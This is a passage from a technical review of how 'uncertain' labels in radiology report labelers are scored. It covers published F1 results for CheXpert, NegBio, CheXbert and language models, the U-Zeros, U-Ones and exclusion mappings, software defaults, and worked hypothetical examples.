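To measure accuracy on uncertain labels alone, researchers treat "uncertain" as the class to find and combine the other three labels into one class. Precision is the share of the labeler's uncertain labels that a radiologist also called uncertain. Recall is the share of the radiologist's uncertain labels that the labeler found.

Irvin and colleagues tested the CheXpert labeler in this way on 1,000 Stanford reports, using the consensus of two radiologists as the reference. They compared it with the NIH's labeler, which combines NegBio's method with automatic mention finders such as MetaMap. Johnson and colleagues later tested the CheXpert labeler and NegBio on the 687 MIMIC-CXR reports from Boston, using one radiologist's labels as the reference. The table gives the F1 for uncertain labels in both tests. A zero means the labeler found none of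 the uncertain cases, and a dash means there is no result.

| Observation | NIH labeler, Stanford | CheXpert labeler, Stanford | CheXpert labeler, Boston | NegBio, Boston | Uncertain cases, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.661 | 0.936 | 0.400 | 0.453 | 17 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.211 | 0.727 | 0 | 0.237 | 14 |
| Consolidation | 0.438 | 0.924 | 0.214 | 0.529 | 17 |
| Edema | 0.535 | 0.796 | 0.207 | 0.169 | 10 |
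| Pleural Effusion | 0.553 | 0.707 | 0.511 | 0.582 | 18 |
| Pneumonia | 0.250 | 0.817 | 0.473 | 0.507 | 62 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.167 | 0.762 | 0.167 | 0.375 | 8 |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | – | 0.854 | 0.069 | 0.065 | 1 |
| Lung Lesion | – | 0.857 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Fracture | – | 0.800 | 0 | 0.500 | 2 |
| Pleural Other | – | 0.769 | – | – | 0 |
| Lung Opacity | – | 0.286 | – | – | 0 |

At Stanford, the CheXpert labeler's macro-average F1 was 0.770 for uncertain labels and 0.899 for negative labels. Its scores for uncertain labels were far higher than those of the NIH's labeler wherever the two can be compared. Some of that lead comes from finding more mentions, since a labeler that misses the word for an enlarged heart can't label it uncertain. Consolidation is a fairer test of the rules for uncertainty, because both labelers found nearly all of its mentions. The CheXpert labeler's F1 for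 uncertain labels was still more than twice as high for that finding.

The weak spot was Lung Opacity, at 0.286. Errors like the one on "suspicious for aspiration" may be part of the reason.

On the Boston reports, the CheXpert labeler's scores fell for every observation in both tests. NegBio's published precision for Cardiomegaly was 0.156 and its recall was 0.5, which means that it labeled 45 reports uncertain and was right about 7, while the CheXpert labeler was right about none.

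Over all observations, the radiologist used the uncertain label 157 times. NegBio found 92 of these cases but gave at least 312 uncertain labels, and the CheXpert labeler found 69 but gave at least 244, so both had a precision below 0.3. On these reports, at least seven in ten of the uncertain labels that any mapping would reassign were therefore ones the radiologist had labeled positive, negative or blank.

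NegBio also outperformed the CheXpert labeler on seven of the ten observations, which reverses the Stanford result. The two results are compatible because Johnson and colleagues gave NegBio the CheXpert phrase lists, so its simpler rules were applied to the same mentions. Manzo and Ive used the CheXpert labeler's output as their ground truth for edema in MIMIC-CXR because of its better results at Stanford. On the Boston reports, however, the CheXpert labeler's F1 for uncertain edema was 0.207 and NegBio's was 0.169, so neither provides a reliable ground truth for uncertain edema.

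### Why the scores fell

The labeler's F1 for uncertain pneumonia was only 0.473 in Boston, probably because the rules that Irvin and colleagues had developed on Stanford reports didn't fit the way Boston radiologists hedge. Missed mentions can't explain most of the drop, since the CheXpert phrase list found 98.6% of the pneumonia mentions in Boston.

The reference labels probably also contributed. Fytas and colleagues obtained the instructions for labeling the Boston reports, which allow findings stated with some doubt to be labeled positive or negative. For example, a report that describes an opacity as "likely representing pneumonia" should count as positive. A labeler that treats every "likely" as a hedge would lose precision under these instructions even if it interpreted the sentence correctly.

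In *CLEAR*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found errors in the same labels, including missing labels for findings that the reports mention. They had GPT-4o relabel the reports and asked a radiologist to decide the cases where the new labels differed from the originals. They also noticed that cautious radiologists tend to choose "uncertain" where others would choose "positive".

Another problem is that only Pneumonia had more than 18 uncertain cases. Enlarged Cardiomediastinum had just one, which is too few to draw any conclusion about recall, although the CheXpert labeler's 27 incorrect uncertain labels for that observation are some evidence about its precision.

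### What CheXbert's 0.798 measures

Smit and colleagues did not publish a separate F1 for CheXbert's uncertain labels. For each observation, they computed one F1 for positive labels, one for negative and one for uncertain, then averaged the three, weighting each by how often the radiologist used that label. The 0.798 is the unweighted mean of these averages over the 14 observations.

Uncertain labels have little effect on this figure because they make up only about 7% of Johnson and colleagues' non-blank labels for the 687 reports. A labeler could therefore score well overall and still be poor at recognizing uncertainty.

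Smit and colleagues counted how many more labels of each kind one labeler got right than another, which is more informative here. The columns give the radiologist's label, and a negative number means the first labeler in the row got fewer right.

| Labelers compared | Uncertain | Positive | Negative | Blank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained only on CheXpert labeler output, against CheXpert labeler | +16 | −22 | +14 | 0 | +8 |
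| CheXbert, against CheXpert labeler | +46 | +11 | +45 | +29 | +131 |
| CheXbert, against a second radiologist | −3 | +56 | +9 | +56 | +118 |

Uncertain labels are rare, but they account for more than a third of CheXbert's net gain over the CheXpert labeler. CheXbert found nearly as many of them as the second radiologist did.

The first row shows what the radiologists' labels added. A network trained only on the CheXpert labeler's output found 16 more uncertain cases than the labeler but 22 fewer positive ones, which fits its mistake with "mild cardiomegaly". CheXbert improved on both.

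Among individual observations, CheXbert improved most over the CheXpert labeler on Pneumonia, which has by far the most uncertain cases. The F1 for Pneumonia rose from 0.684 to 0.835. For Lung Opacity and Lung Lesion, CheXbert scored about 0.02 lower than the CheXpert labeler, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

These counts include only correct labels, so they measure recall but not how many reports CheXbert wrongly labeled uncertain. Such errors were the larger problem for the two rule-based labelers.

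### CheXpert++

McDermott, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Chexpert++*, also trained a BERT model on the CheXpert labeler's output, but they wanted a faster copy of the labeler that gives probabilities and can be used while training other neural networks. Their model, CheXpert++, labels single sentences and has no method for combining sentence labels into labels for a report.

CheXpert++ closely copies the CheXpert labeler, giving the same label 99.81% of the time on sentences it had not seen. Always giving each observation's most common label would match about 91% of the time, because most sentences don't mention most observations. The few disagreements are mostly about whether a mention is positive, negative or uncertain.

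A clinician reviewed about 500 of those disagreements without knowing which model had produced which label. They preferred CheXpert++ in 60% of cases and the CheXpert labeler in 27%, and rejected both labels in 12%. Like CheXbert after its first training stage, CheXpert++ corrected some of the rules' mistakes even though it had learned only from the rules.

McDermott and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the CheXpert labeler. They drew ten sentences for every label of every observation, 540 in total, and two clinicians labeled each one. The labeler had marked about a quarter of these sentences as uncertain. It agreed with one clinician on 69.8% of the sentences and with the other on 71.6%. Its accuracy on ordinary reports would be higher, because rare labels make up a much larger share of this sample than of real reports.

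The two clinicians agreed on only 78.2% of the sentences, so the labeler's 70% is better than it looks. Their disagreement also limits how well any labeler can score on such a sample.

One of the clinicians then spent about three hours labeling the 1,086 sentences on which CheXpert++ was least confident. After brief training on these, its accuracy rose from 72.0% to 79.1%. But the same clinician also labeled the test sentences, so the model may partly have learned that person's habits. The improvement was much smaller when measured against the other clinician's labels.

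### Language models as labelers

A large language model can label a report from written instructions alone. Fytas and colleagues tested four of them on the 687 Boston reports, along with RadPert, their own rule-based labeler. RadPert applies its rules to the output of RadGraph, a neural network that marks each finding in a report as present, absent or uncertain. The table compares these labelers' F1 for uncertain labels on the five competition observations with Johnson and colleagues' result for the CheXpert labeler.

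| Observation | CheXpert labeler | RadPert | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 2 70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.400 | 0.386 | 0.301 | 0.364 | 0.310 | 0.406 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0 | 0.093 | 0.385 | 0 | 0.476 | 0.474 |
| Consolidation | 0.214 | 0.665 | 0.258 | 0.236 | 0.454 | 0.651 |
| Edema | 0.207 | 0.395 | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.202 | 0.498 |
| Pleural Effusion | 0.511 | 0.422 | 0.483 | 0.488 | 0.583 | 0.469 |

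None of these labelers is reliable on uncertain findings, and none is best on every finding. The scores are also imprecise because there are so few cases. For example, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 Turbo on Edema runs from 0.222 to 0.714. The results for Pneumonia, which has 62 cases, are more reliable. Gemini and Llama 2 both scored about 0.70 on it and RadPert scored 0.67, well above the CheXpert labeler's 0.473.

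Fytas and colleagues then gave each model RadPert's labels, with the relevant sentences, and let it revise its answers. This improved the models' overall scores but not their uncertain labels. For Cardiomegaly, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.474 to 0.248 and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 0.476 to 0.096.

Fytas and colleagues' scores are not comparable with those Smit and colleagues reported for CheXbert, although both papers used the same 687 reports. The CheXpert labeler's overall F1 for Pneumonia is 0.684 in Smit and colleagues' results but only about 0.59 in those of Fytas and colleagues. The labeler was the same, so the reference labels probably differed. Two radiologists annotated these reports, and Smit and colleagues used only one radiologist's labels as the reference.

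Jiang and colleagues compared CheXbert with language models on 100 abnormal MIMIC-CXR reports. Three radiologists labeled each report independently and settled their differences by majority vote or, for 32 of the 1,300 labels, by discussion. This is a more careful reference than one radiologist's labels. The table shows some of the results for finding positive and negative labels.

| Labeler | Positive F1, average of 13 observations | Positive F1, pooled | Negative F1, average of 13 observations | Negative F1, pooled |
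|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert labeler | 0.674 | 0.888 | 0.522 | 0.948 |
| CheXbert | 0.695 | 0.897 | 0.498 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.805 | 0.934 | 0.476 | 0.815 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, five examples | 0.794 | 0.924 | 0.744 | 0.958 |

The language models were better than CheXbert at finding positive labels. Their lead was 10 or 11 points in the average over observations but only about 3 or 4 points in the pooled score, so most of the lead comes from rare observations, which have few cases among 100 reports. GPT-4o was clearly worse than CheXbert on negative labels when it had only instructions.

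The test does not score uncertain labels. The radiologists chose among five levels, from "confidently absent" to "confidently present", and Jiang and colleagues merged "likely present" into positive and "likely absent" into negative. "Likely reflecting compressive atelectasis" therefore counts as positive, and a labeler that marks it uncertain has missed a positive finding. The results show which labeler best fits that convention, which CheXbert had no chance to learn, while the Llama model was given five examples of it.

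*MOSAIC* (Schiavone, Fraccaro and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim, but its evidence is weaker. The team trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model, on 535 of the hand-labeled Boston reports and tested it on 100 others. They report an F1 of 0.88 and compare it with CheXbert's published 0.798.

They did not run CheXbert on their 100 reports. The CheXbert in that comparison was trained only on Stanford labels, whereas their model was trained on reports from the same collection as its test reports. Without that training, MedGemma-4B scored 55. It is also unclear what the 88 measures, because it is labeled a weighted F1 in the text and an F1 for positive findings in the results table. Still, the result suggests that a few hundred local labels can turn a small model into a good labeler for one hospital's reports.

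The language models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable. But with better models, radiologists will still disagree about what counts as uncertain.

### Doubt without a marker word

Rule-based labelers often miss doubt expressed without a marker word such as "possible" or "may", and the other labelers seem to have trouble with it too.

Johnson and colleagues' radiologist marked Cardiomegaly uncertain in 14 reports. The CheXpert labeler and Llama 2 identified none of these uncertain cases, and even the best language models had an F1 below 0.5. One likely reason is that reports often leave the heart's size unclear without using a word for doubt, as in "the cardiac contours are stable". CheXbert labeled similar wording correctly in the two "unchanged" examples, but Smit and colleagues don't report how often it gets such wording right.

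Uncertain lung lesions were harder still. The CheXpert labeler and NegBio missed all eight, and GPT-4 Turbo's F1 was 0.287.

Human readers also disagree about some hedges. Boston radiologists often write "minimal if any pleural effusion", and Fytas and colleagues found that the reference labels for this phrase are inconsistent. RadPert usually marks it uncertain, which lowered its precision for Pleural Effusion. The phrase allows for a small effusion or none, so a reader could defend either a positive or a negative label, but an evaluator who needs two classes has to choose one.

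## Choosing what an uncertain label counts as

An evaluator can count an uncertain label as negative, count it as positive, leave the case out, or keep "uncertain" as its own class. In the table, 1 stands for the positive class and 0 for the other class.

| Rule | Positive | Uncertain | Negative | Blank | What F1 then measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain-as-negative (U-Zeros) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Agreement on which findings are present |
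| Uncertain-as-positive (U-Ones) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Agreement on which findings are present or possible |
| Dropping uncertain cases | 1 | Left out | 0 | 0 | Agreement on which findings are present, in cases without a hedge |
| Four classes | Own class | Own class | Own class | Own class | Agreement on the exact label |

### One pair of reports under each rule

In *Interactive and Explainable Region-guided Radiology Report Generation*, Tanida and colleagues show a few generated reports next to the radiologists' own. In one pair, the radiologist describes opacities at the bases of both lungs, "likely reflecting atelectasis, though cannot exclude developing infectious process". The radiologist also reports an unchanged heart outline and a small pleural effusion. The generated report asserts atelectasis and an effusion, calls the heart size normal and doesn't mention infection.

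They don't give the labels for this pair. The next table shows four of the 14 observations, assuming a labeler that marks all three of the radiologist's open statements as uncertain.

| Observation | Reference report | Generated report | U-Zeros | U-Ones | Dropping | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural Effusion | Positive | Positive | True positive | True positive | True positive | Match |
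| Atelectasis | Uncertain | Positive | False positive | True positive | Left out | Mismatch |
| Pneumonia | Uncertain | Blank | No error | False negative | Left out | Mismatch |
| Cardiomegaly | Uncertain | Negative | No error | False negative | Left out | Mismatch |

U-Zeros penalizes the system for asserting atelectasis that the radiologist only thought likely, but not for leaving out a possible infection. U-Ones does the reverse. It also penalizes the system for writing "heart size is normal" when the radiologist wrote only that the heart had not changed, even though the heart size may well be normal.

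### Where the names come from

Irvin and colleagues introduced names such as U-Ones for ways to train an image classifier, a program that takes a chest X-ray and gives the probability of each observation. Their training labels came from the CheXpert labeler, so many were uncertain. They compared five ways of using them:

- **U-Zeros** replaces every uncertain label with a negative one.
- **U-Ones** replaces every uncertain label with a positive one.
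- **U-Ignore** skips uncertain labels when calculating the classifier's error. An X-ray with an uncertain label for edema still contributes its labels for the other observations.
- **U-SelfTrained** first trains a classifier with U-Ignore. That classifier predicts a probability for each uncertain label, and the predictions replace those labels in further training.
- **U-MultiClass** treats "uncertain" as a third class during training. The final prediction uses only the positive and negative classes.

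When a classifier is trained on these labels, only the training data has uncertain labels. Irvin and colleagues tested the classifiers against radiologists who had looked at the images, and reduced the radiologists' answers to positive or negative. They could therefore try all five methods of handling uncertain labels and see which classifier predicted best.

In scoring, both the reference report and the generated report can be uncertain, and there is no separate record of what the patient had. If a system's F1 rises when the evaluator switches from U-Zeros to U-Ones, that does not make U-Ones the better mapping, because only the scoring method has changed.

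Some of the five methods also work differently in scoring than in training. With U-Ignore, the evaluator has to decide whether to drop a case when the generated report hedges. U-SelfTrained has no direct equivalent in scoring. An evaluator would need an image classifier to decide what the radiologist's hedge meant, and F1 would then partly measure agreement with that classifier. U-MultiClass uses the uncertain class only to help training, whereas in four-class scoring a wrong "uncertain" label lowers the score.

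Irvin and colleagues also compared the CheXpert labeler's output with radiologists' readings of the same images. For this comparison, they calculated a best case, with every uncertain label counted as correct, and a worst case, with every one counted as wrong, instead of using either mapping. This works because the radiologists' readings had no uncertain labels.

### Counting uncertain as negative

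The best reason for U-Zeros is that an assertion and a hedge can lead to different decisions. A doctor may treat a patient whose report says "pneumonia" but order another test if the report says "pneumonia cannot be excluded". U-Zeros counts a false positive when the generated report asserts a finding that the radiologist only suspected.

This mapping also keeps uncertain labels out of the positive class. Most of the uncertain labels that NegBio and the CheXpert labeler gave the Boston reports were wrong.

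The drawback of counting uncertain labels as negative is that a hedge affects the score only when the other report says the finding is present. If the radiologist writes "cannot exclude pneumothorax", a generated report gets no credit for repeating the warning and no penalty for omitting it. For findings that radiologists usually hedge, such as pneumonia, most of the reports that raise the finding no longer count as positive.

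Under U-Zeros, a report that mentions only a possible pneumonia has no positive labels, because an uncertain abnormality also prevents a positive No Finding. Kontogeorgis and colleagues count uncertain labels as not positive, so uncertain findings may explain some of their 12 pairs without positive labels.

### Counting uncertain as positive

The best argument for U-Ones is that radiologists often hedge about findings they consider likely. Irvin and colleagues expected radiologists to use phrases such as "possible atelectasis" to describe the most likely finding in the image, not to express real doubt.

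Omitting a hedged finding can also be a real error. In another of Tanida and colleagues' examples, the radiologist writes that a small effusion on the left "cannot be excluded", and the generated report doesn't mention it, which they describe as a miss by their system. The error doesn't affect F1 under either mapping, because the radiologist also reports an effusion on the right, which makes Pleural Effusion positive for the whole report.

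The line between asserting and hedging a finding is not very reliable either. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, trained systems to stop omitting findings and asked a radiologist to check some of the training reports against the X-rays. Of 20 findings that the original reports asserted, the radiologist judged 14 to be clinically correct, was unsure about four and rejected two. According to the paper, the problem was that the original reports had overstated the certainty of the diagnosis. Their writers may have had good reason to be more certain, since they probably also had side views of the chest. Still, one radiologist can write "effusion" where another would write "possible effusion", and U-Ones counts both as positive.

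The drawback of counting uncertain labels as positive is that it also treats very different statements alike. "Large pleural effusion" and "minimal if any pleural effusion" can both count as positive. "Atelectasis versus consolidation" can count as two positive findings, although the radiologist may be offering them as alternatives. "Heart size is stable" can count as an enlarged heart.

If uncertain counts as positive, a system that put "possible" in front of every finding would also get the same score as one that asserted them all, provided the labeler recognized the hedges. This matters when developers use F1 to choose between versions of a system, as Kobayashi and colleagues did with their fine-tuned models, because hedging where the radiologist does wouldn't raise a version's score.

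### Leaving uncertain cases out

Excluding uncertain labels from F1 means the evaluator doesn't have to guess what a hedge meant. If the radiologist didn't commit to an answer, the report is a poor standard for judging that finding. *HERO* (2026), which presents a system that writes out its reasoning before it answers, excludes uncertain labels and calls this the "standard CheXbert ignore convention".

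"Excluding uncertain labels" can mean two different things:

- **Drop a case if the reference report is uncertain.** Every system is then scored on the same cases. But a generated report can still hedge on one of them, so the evaluator still needs a mapping for the generated reports.
- **Drop a case if either report is uncertain.** This needs no mapping, but the generated report now helps to determine which cases count. A system could avoid errors by hedging on every difficult finding, and two systems could get scores from different sets of cases.

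Both versions discard a lot of data, including most of the CheXpert studies with a positive or uncertain label for Consolidation or Pneumonia.

The cases left after dropping uncertain labels are also likely to be easier. Irvin and colleagues compare this approach, U-Ignore, to deleting incomplete records in statistics, which can bias a result unless the data are missing at random. Uncertain labels don't occur at random. For Cardiomegaly, most came from borderline cases such as "minimal cardiac enlargement".

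In one test, Kobayashi and colleagues measure how well systems detect particular types of a finding, such as small effusions on one side. They keep only cases with an explicit positive or negative mention of the finding in the reference report, so they drop blank labels as well as uncertain ones.

Their reason is that radiologists don't mention everything they could see. They had two radiologists review X-rays from CheXpert and counted a finding as present if either considered it at least probable. The table compares the results with the original reports.

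| Finding | Present but not mentioned, out of all present | Present, out of all not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |
| Atelectasis | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Cardiomegaly | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

Counting a blank label as negative is right in most cases, because when a report didn't mention a finding, the finding was usually absent, even by this generous standard. But a blank label doesn't mean the report ruled the finding out, since the original reports left out nearly half of the enlarged hearts.

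Dropping blank labels also excludes many potential false positives. If the radiologist doesn't mention the heart and the generated report wrongly includes cardiomegaly, the error doesn't count. In a larger test that also uses only known positives and negatives, Kobayashi and colleagues report an F1 of up to 0.929 for pleural effusion. That score isn't comparable with an F1 that counts blank labels as negative.

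An evaluator can also drop more than the uncertain label. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) studied image models, not generated reports. They treated an uncertain label as missing for that finding only, and an unmentioned finding as absent. But they also removed every frontal X-ray in CheXpert that had an uncertain label for any of five findings, a total of 33,351 X-rays, or about one in six. They did not do the same with MIMIC-CXR. In report scoring, the equivalent would be to discard a whole pair of reports because of one uncertain label.

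A single paper can use more than one rule. *HERO* excludes uncertain labels from F1, but when it checks whether the system's reasoning supports its answers, a disease counts as part of the reasoning if its label there is positive or uncertain. Kobayashi and colleagues drop uncertain cases in the test described above but combine uncertain with positive in three error rates:

- **Omission:** the reference report is positive or uncertain, and the generated report is blank.
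- **Wrong value:** the reference report is positive or uncertain, and the generated report is negative.
- **Hallucination:** the reference report is negative, and the generated report is positive or uncertain.

The rates for omissions and wrong values distinguish findings the system failed to mention from those it denied. F1 counts both as false negatives.

### Keeping uncertain as its own class

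Four-class scoring is the only one of these rules that rewards a generated report for being uncertain about the same findings as the radiologist. The evaluator calculates a separate F1 for each label. For "uncertain", a true positive means both reports are uncertain about the finding. If the radiologist is uncertain but the generated report asserts or denies the finding, that counts as a false negative.

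*CliQ-RRG* (Raghaw, Dar and colleagues, 2026) scores an image classifier inside its system on all four labels, but does not score the system's generated reports this way. For each of 13 observations, the classifier predicts from a MIMIC-CXR image which label CheXbert gave the radiologist's report.

| Label | Share of cases (%) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 28.4 | 0.541 | 0.558 | 0.549 |
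| Negative | 41.2 | 0.612 | 0.634 | 0.623 |
| Uncertain | 12.6 | 0.389 | 0.402 | 0.395 |
| Not mentioned | 17.8 | 0.442 | 0.466 | 0.454 |

The uncertain label was, unsurprisingly, the hardest to predict, since an image can't fully show how cautiously a radiologist will write, and some of CheXbert's uncertain labels are probably wrong. The system's final output doesn't include this label anyway, only questions with yes-or-no answers and a short summary.

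Using four classes makes the result harder to summarize. The average of the four F1 scores is 0.505, and it gives "uncertain" the same weight as "negative", which is more than three times as common. Raghaw and colleagues list this 0.505 in the same table as an F1 of 0.610 for their generated reports. Unless the 0.610 is also an average over four labels, the two numbers measure different things.

Four-class scoring also treats all mismatches alike. If the radiologist suspects a pneumothorax, a generated report counts as equally wrong whether it asserts one or rules it out.

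It also penalizes differences that may not matter. If one report says "no pleural effusion" and the other doesn't mention effusions, the labels don't match. Tanida and colleagues consider it arbitrary whether a radiologist describes a normal region and don't think a system can learn to predict it. That is a good reason to put negative and blank in the same class, as the two common mappings do.

### What published papers do

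For their system, RGRG, Tanida and colleagues followed the mappings of two earlier papers in turn. The two papers map uncertain labels in opposite ways, and they also differ in the observations they cover and the average they use.

| | Miura and colleagues (2021) | Nicolson and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | *Improving factual completeness and consistency of image-to-text radiology report generation* | *Improving chest X-ray report generation by leveraging warm-starting* |
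| Uncertain counts as | Positive | Negative |
| Observations | 5 | 14 |
| Average | Micro | Example-based |

RGRG therefore has two sets of clinical-efficacy scores that differ in three respects, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the mapping. Tanida and colleagues recommend clinical-efficacy scores as a fairer comparison than word overlap, but the scores are comparable only if the papers also use the same mapping.

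Papers from 2026 still differ on whether to count uncertain labels as positive. *PACER* (2026) does so when it calculates a micro-F1 over 14 observations, while Kontogeorgis and colleagues count only positive labels. *PACER* takes the scores of three competing systems from an earlier paper, so its comparison with them is fair only if that paper also counted uncertain labels as positive. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* counts uncertain labels as positive when it tests its own version of CheXbert, retrained to label a system's written reasoning.

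Practice varies so much that calling a method "standard" does little to identify it. *HERO* uses the word for excluding uncertain labels. *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) says it converts CheXbert's labels to two classes "using standard protocols described in the literature", which could mean either U-Zeros or U-Ones.

Other papers use both mappings. Hyland and colleagues calculated every F1 for MAIRA-1 twice, once counting uncertain as negative and once as positive, so that others could compare results under either mapping. They credit Irvin and colleagues with doing this first, although Irvin's CheXpert paper used the two mappings to train classifiers, not to score reports.

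*Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses U-Ones for its main results and analyzes U-Zeros separately because the two mappings "define different report-observation targets". Likewise, U-Ones and U-Zeros scores for generated reports measure different quantities.

### What the software does by default

Many evaluators use existing software, which may already determine what an uncertain label counts as. RadEval, a toolkit for evaluating radiology reports, includes *f1chexbert.py*, which runs CheXbert and converts its labels in one of two modes.

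| CheXbert's label | "rrg" mode (default) | "classification" mode |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertain | 1 | −1 |
| Negative | 0 | 0 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 |

The default is therefore U-Ones. The function that calculates F1 always labels reports in this mode. Anyone who wants U-Zeros has to get the labels in "classification" mode, change each −1 to 0 and calculate F1 separately. That mode isn't enough for four-class scoring, because it gives negative and blank the same value.

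As an exception to the default, if the user names an existing file of saved reference labels, the program reads those instead of labeling the reference reports again. It doesn't check which mapping produced them, so if the file was made with U-Zeros, the reference reports would be scored differently from the generated reports.

A paper that says only that it used "f1chexbert" may have adopted the default. RadEval describes its file as a drop-in replacement for an earlier version with the same name, and says the evaluation logic is unchanged. This suggests but doesn't prove that the earlier version also counted uncertain as positive, and other copies may differ.

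The same caution applies to scores from the code for R2Gen, Chen and colleagues' memory-driven system, and from ReXrank, a public leaderboard for generated reports. A reader can't tell from either name how uncertain labels were mapped, and has to check the version of the code that produced the score.

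## How the mapping changes F1, with worked numbers

Counting uncertain findings as positive (U-Ones) instead of negative (U-Zeros) can raise F1, lower it or leave it unchanged for the same reports. The result depends on what the system writes about findings the radiologist hedged, and on which findings the system hedges.

### The nine counts behind a score

For a single observation, each report is positive (P), uncertain (U) or neither (N). N covers both negative and blank labels, because both mappings put them in the same class. *VisualCheXbert* (2021), for example, changed blank labels to negative, then tried treating uncertain labels as positive and as negative.

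Every pair of reports therefore belongs to one of nine cells. The first letter of a cell's name gives the reference label and the second gives the generated label, so PU means the finding is positive in the radiologist's report and uncertain in the generated one. The table gives the counts for System A, a hypothetical system tested on 1,000 pairs.

| Cell | Reference | Generated | System A | U-Zeros | U-Ones |
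|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP | Positive | Positive | 120 | True positive | True positive |
| PU | Positive | Uncertain | 20 | False negative | True positive |
| PN | Positive | Neither | 60 | False negative | False negative |
| UP | Uncertain | Positive | 30 | False positive | True positive |
| UU | Uncertain | Uncertain | 15 | Not counted | True positive |
| UN | Uncertain | Neither | 55 | Not counted | False negative |
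| NP | Neither | Positive | 50 | False positive | False positive |
| NU | Neither | Uncertain | 15 | Not counted | False positive |
| NN | Neither | Neither | 635 | Not counted | Not counted |

The mapping affects five of the nine cells. Switching to U-Ones turns PU, UP and UU into true positives, which raises F1, and turns UN and NU into errors, which lowers it.

Let T be the number of true positives and E the number of errors (false positives plus false negatives):

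U-Zeros: T = PP, and E = PU + PN + UP + NP

U-Ones: T = PP + PU + UP + UU, and E = PN + UN + NP + NU

F1 is 2T / (2T + E). Dividing the top and bottom by T gives

F1 = 2 / (2 + E/T)

F1 depends only on the ratio of errors to true positives, so U-Ones gives a higher score than U-Zeros exactly when its ratio is lower. The split between false positives and false negatives doesn't matter, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) also points out for the F1 of each class in a macro average.

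For System A, U-Zeros gives 120 true positives (T) and 160 errors (E), so E/T is 1.33 and F1 is 0.600. U-Ones gives 185 true positives and 180 errors, so E/T is 0.97 and F1 is 0.673. F1 rises despite the additional errors because true positives increase proportionally more.

### What a generated hedge is worth

System A hedges about the finding in 50 of its reports. Two hypothetical systems, B and C, produce the same reports as A, except that in those 50, B denies the finding and C asserts it.

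| System | PP | PU | PN | UP | UU | UN | NP | NU | NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hedges) | 120 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 15 | 55 | 50 | 15 | 635 |
| B (denies instead) | 120 | 0 | 80 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 50 | 0 | 650 |
| C (asserts instead) | 140 | 0 | 60 | 45 | 0 | 55 | 65 | 0 | 635 |

| System | U-Zeros precision | U-Zeros recall | U-Zeros F1 | U-Ones precision | U-Ones recall | U-Ones F1 |
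|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.740 | 0.617 | 0.673 |
| B | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| C | 0.560 | 0.700 | 0.622 | 0.740 | 0.617 | 0.673 |

U-Zeros counts a generated hedge as a denial, so A and B have identical scores under it. A and C have identical scores under U-Ones, which counts a hedge as an assertion. Neither mapping gives A extra credit for hedging in the 15 reports where the radiologist also hedged, because A would score the same by asserting the finding under U-Ones or by not mentioning it under U-Zeros.

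Under U-Zeros, C has a higher F1 than A even though 30 of its 50 new assertions are wrong. Extra positives raise F1 whenever the fraction that are correct exceeds half the current F1. A's F1 is 0.600, so the threshold is 30%, and 20 of the 50 new assertions (40%) match a positive reference.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove a general version of this rule. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, it maximizes F1 by marking a label positive when the probability is at least half the best F1 it can reach. That threshold is never above 50%. A developer who tunes a system for F1 under U-Zeros therefore has a reason to make it assert findings that are probably absent from the reference report. Under U-Ones the developer has the same reason to include doubtful findings, but the system can hedge them and get the same score.

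### When counting uncertain as positive lowers F1

System D never hedges, and it seldom mentions the findings that radiologists hedge. Its counts are PP 120, PN 80, UP 5, UN 95, NP 75 and NN 625.

Under U-Zeros, the third system has 120 true positives and 160 errors, the same as A and B, so its F1 is also 0.600. Under U-Ones, it has 125 true positives and 250 errors, so its F1 is 0.500. The three systems tie under U-Zeros but score 0.673, 0.600 and 0.500 under U-Ones.

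B and D both assert the finding in 200 reports, and 120 of those assertions match a positive reference. Of the other 80, B makes 30 in the 100 reports where the radiologist hedged the finding, while D makes only 5 there. For a system that never hedges, the break-even share is again half its F1 under U-Zeros. Here that is 30%, the same share of hedged findings that B asserts, so B's score doesn't change.

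The rule also works for systems that hedge. U-Ones gives a higher F1 than U-Zeros if the number of new true positives (PU + UP + UU), divided by the total number of uncertain labels across the two sets of reports, is more than half the U-Zeros F1. For A, this ratio is 65/150, or 0.43.

A rise in F1 under U-Ones can also reflect less improvement than it seems to, because U-Ones makes the observation more common and high scores easier to get. According to Lipton and colleagues, a classifier with no information maximizes its expected F1 by marking every case positive. In this test set, that strategy scores 0.333 under U-Zeros, where 200 of the 1,000 references are positive, and 0.462 under U-Ones, where 300 are. System A's lead over this strategy shrinks from 0.267 to 0.211, although its own score rises. System D's score of 0.500 is only slightly higher than the 0.462 from marking every report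 positive.

### Which observations the mapping affects most

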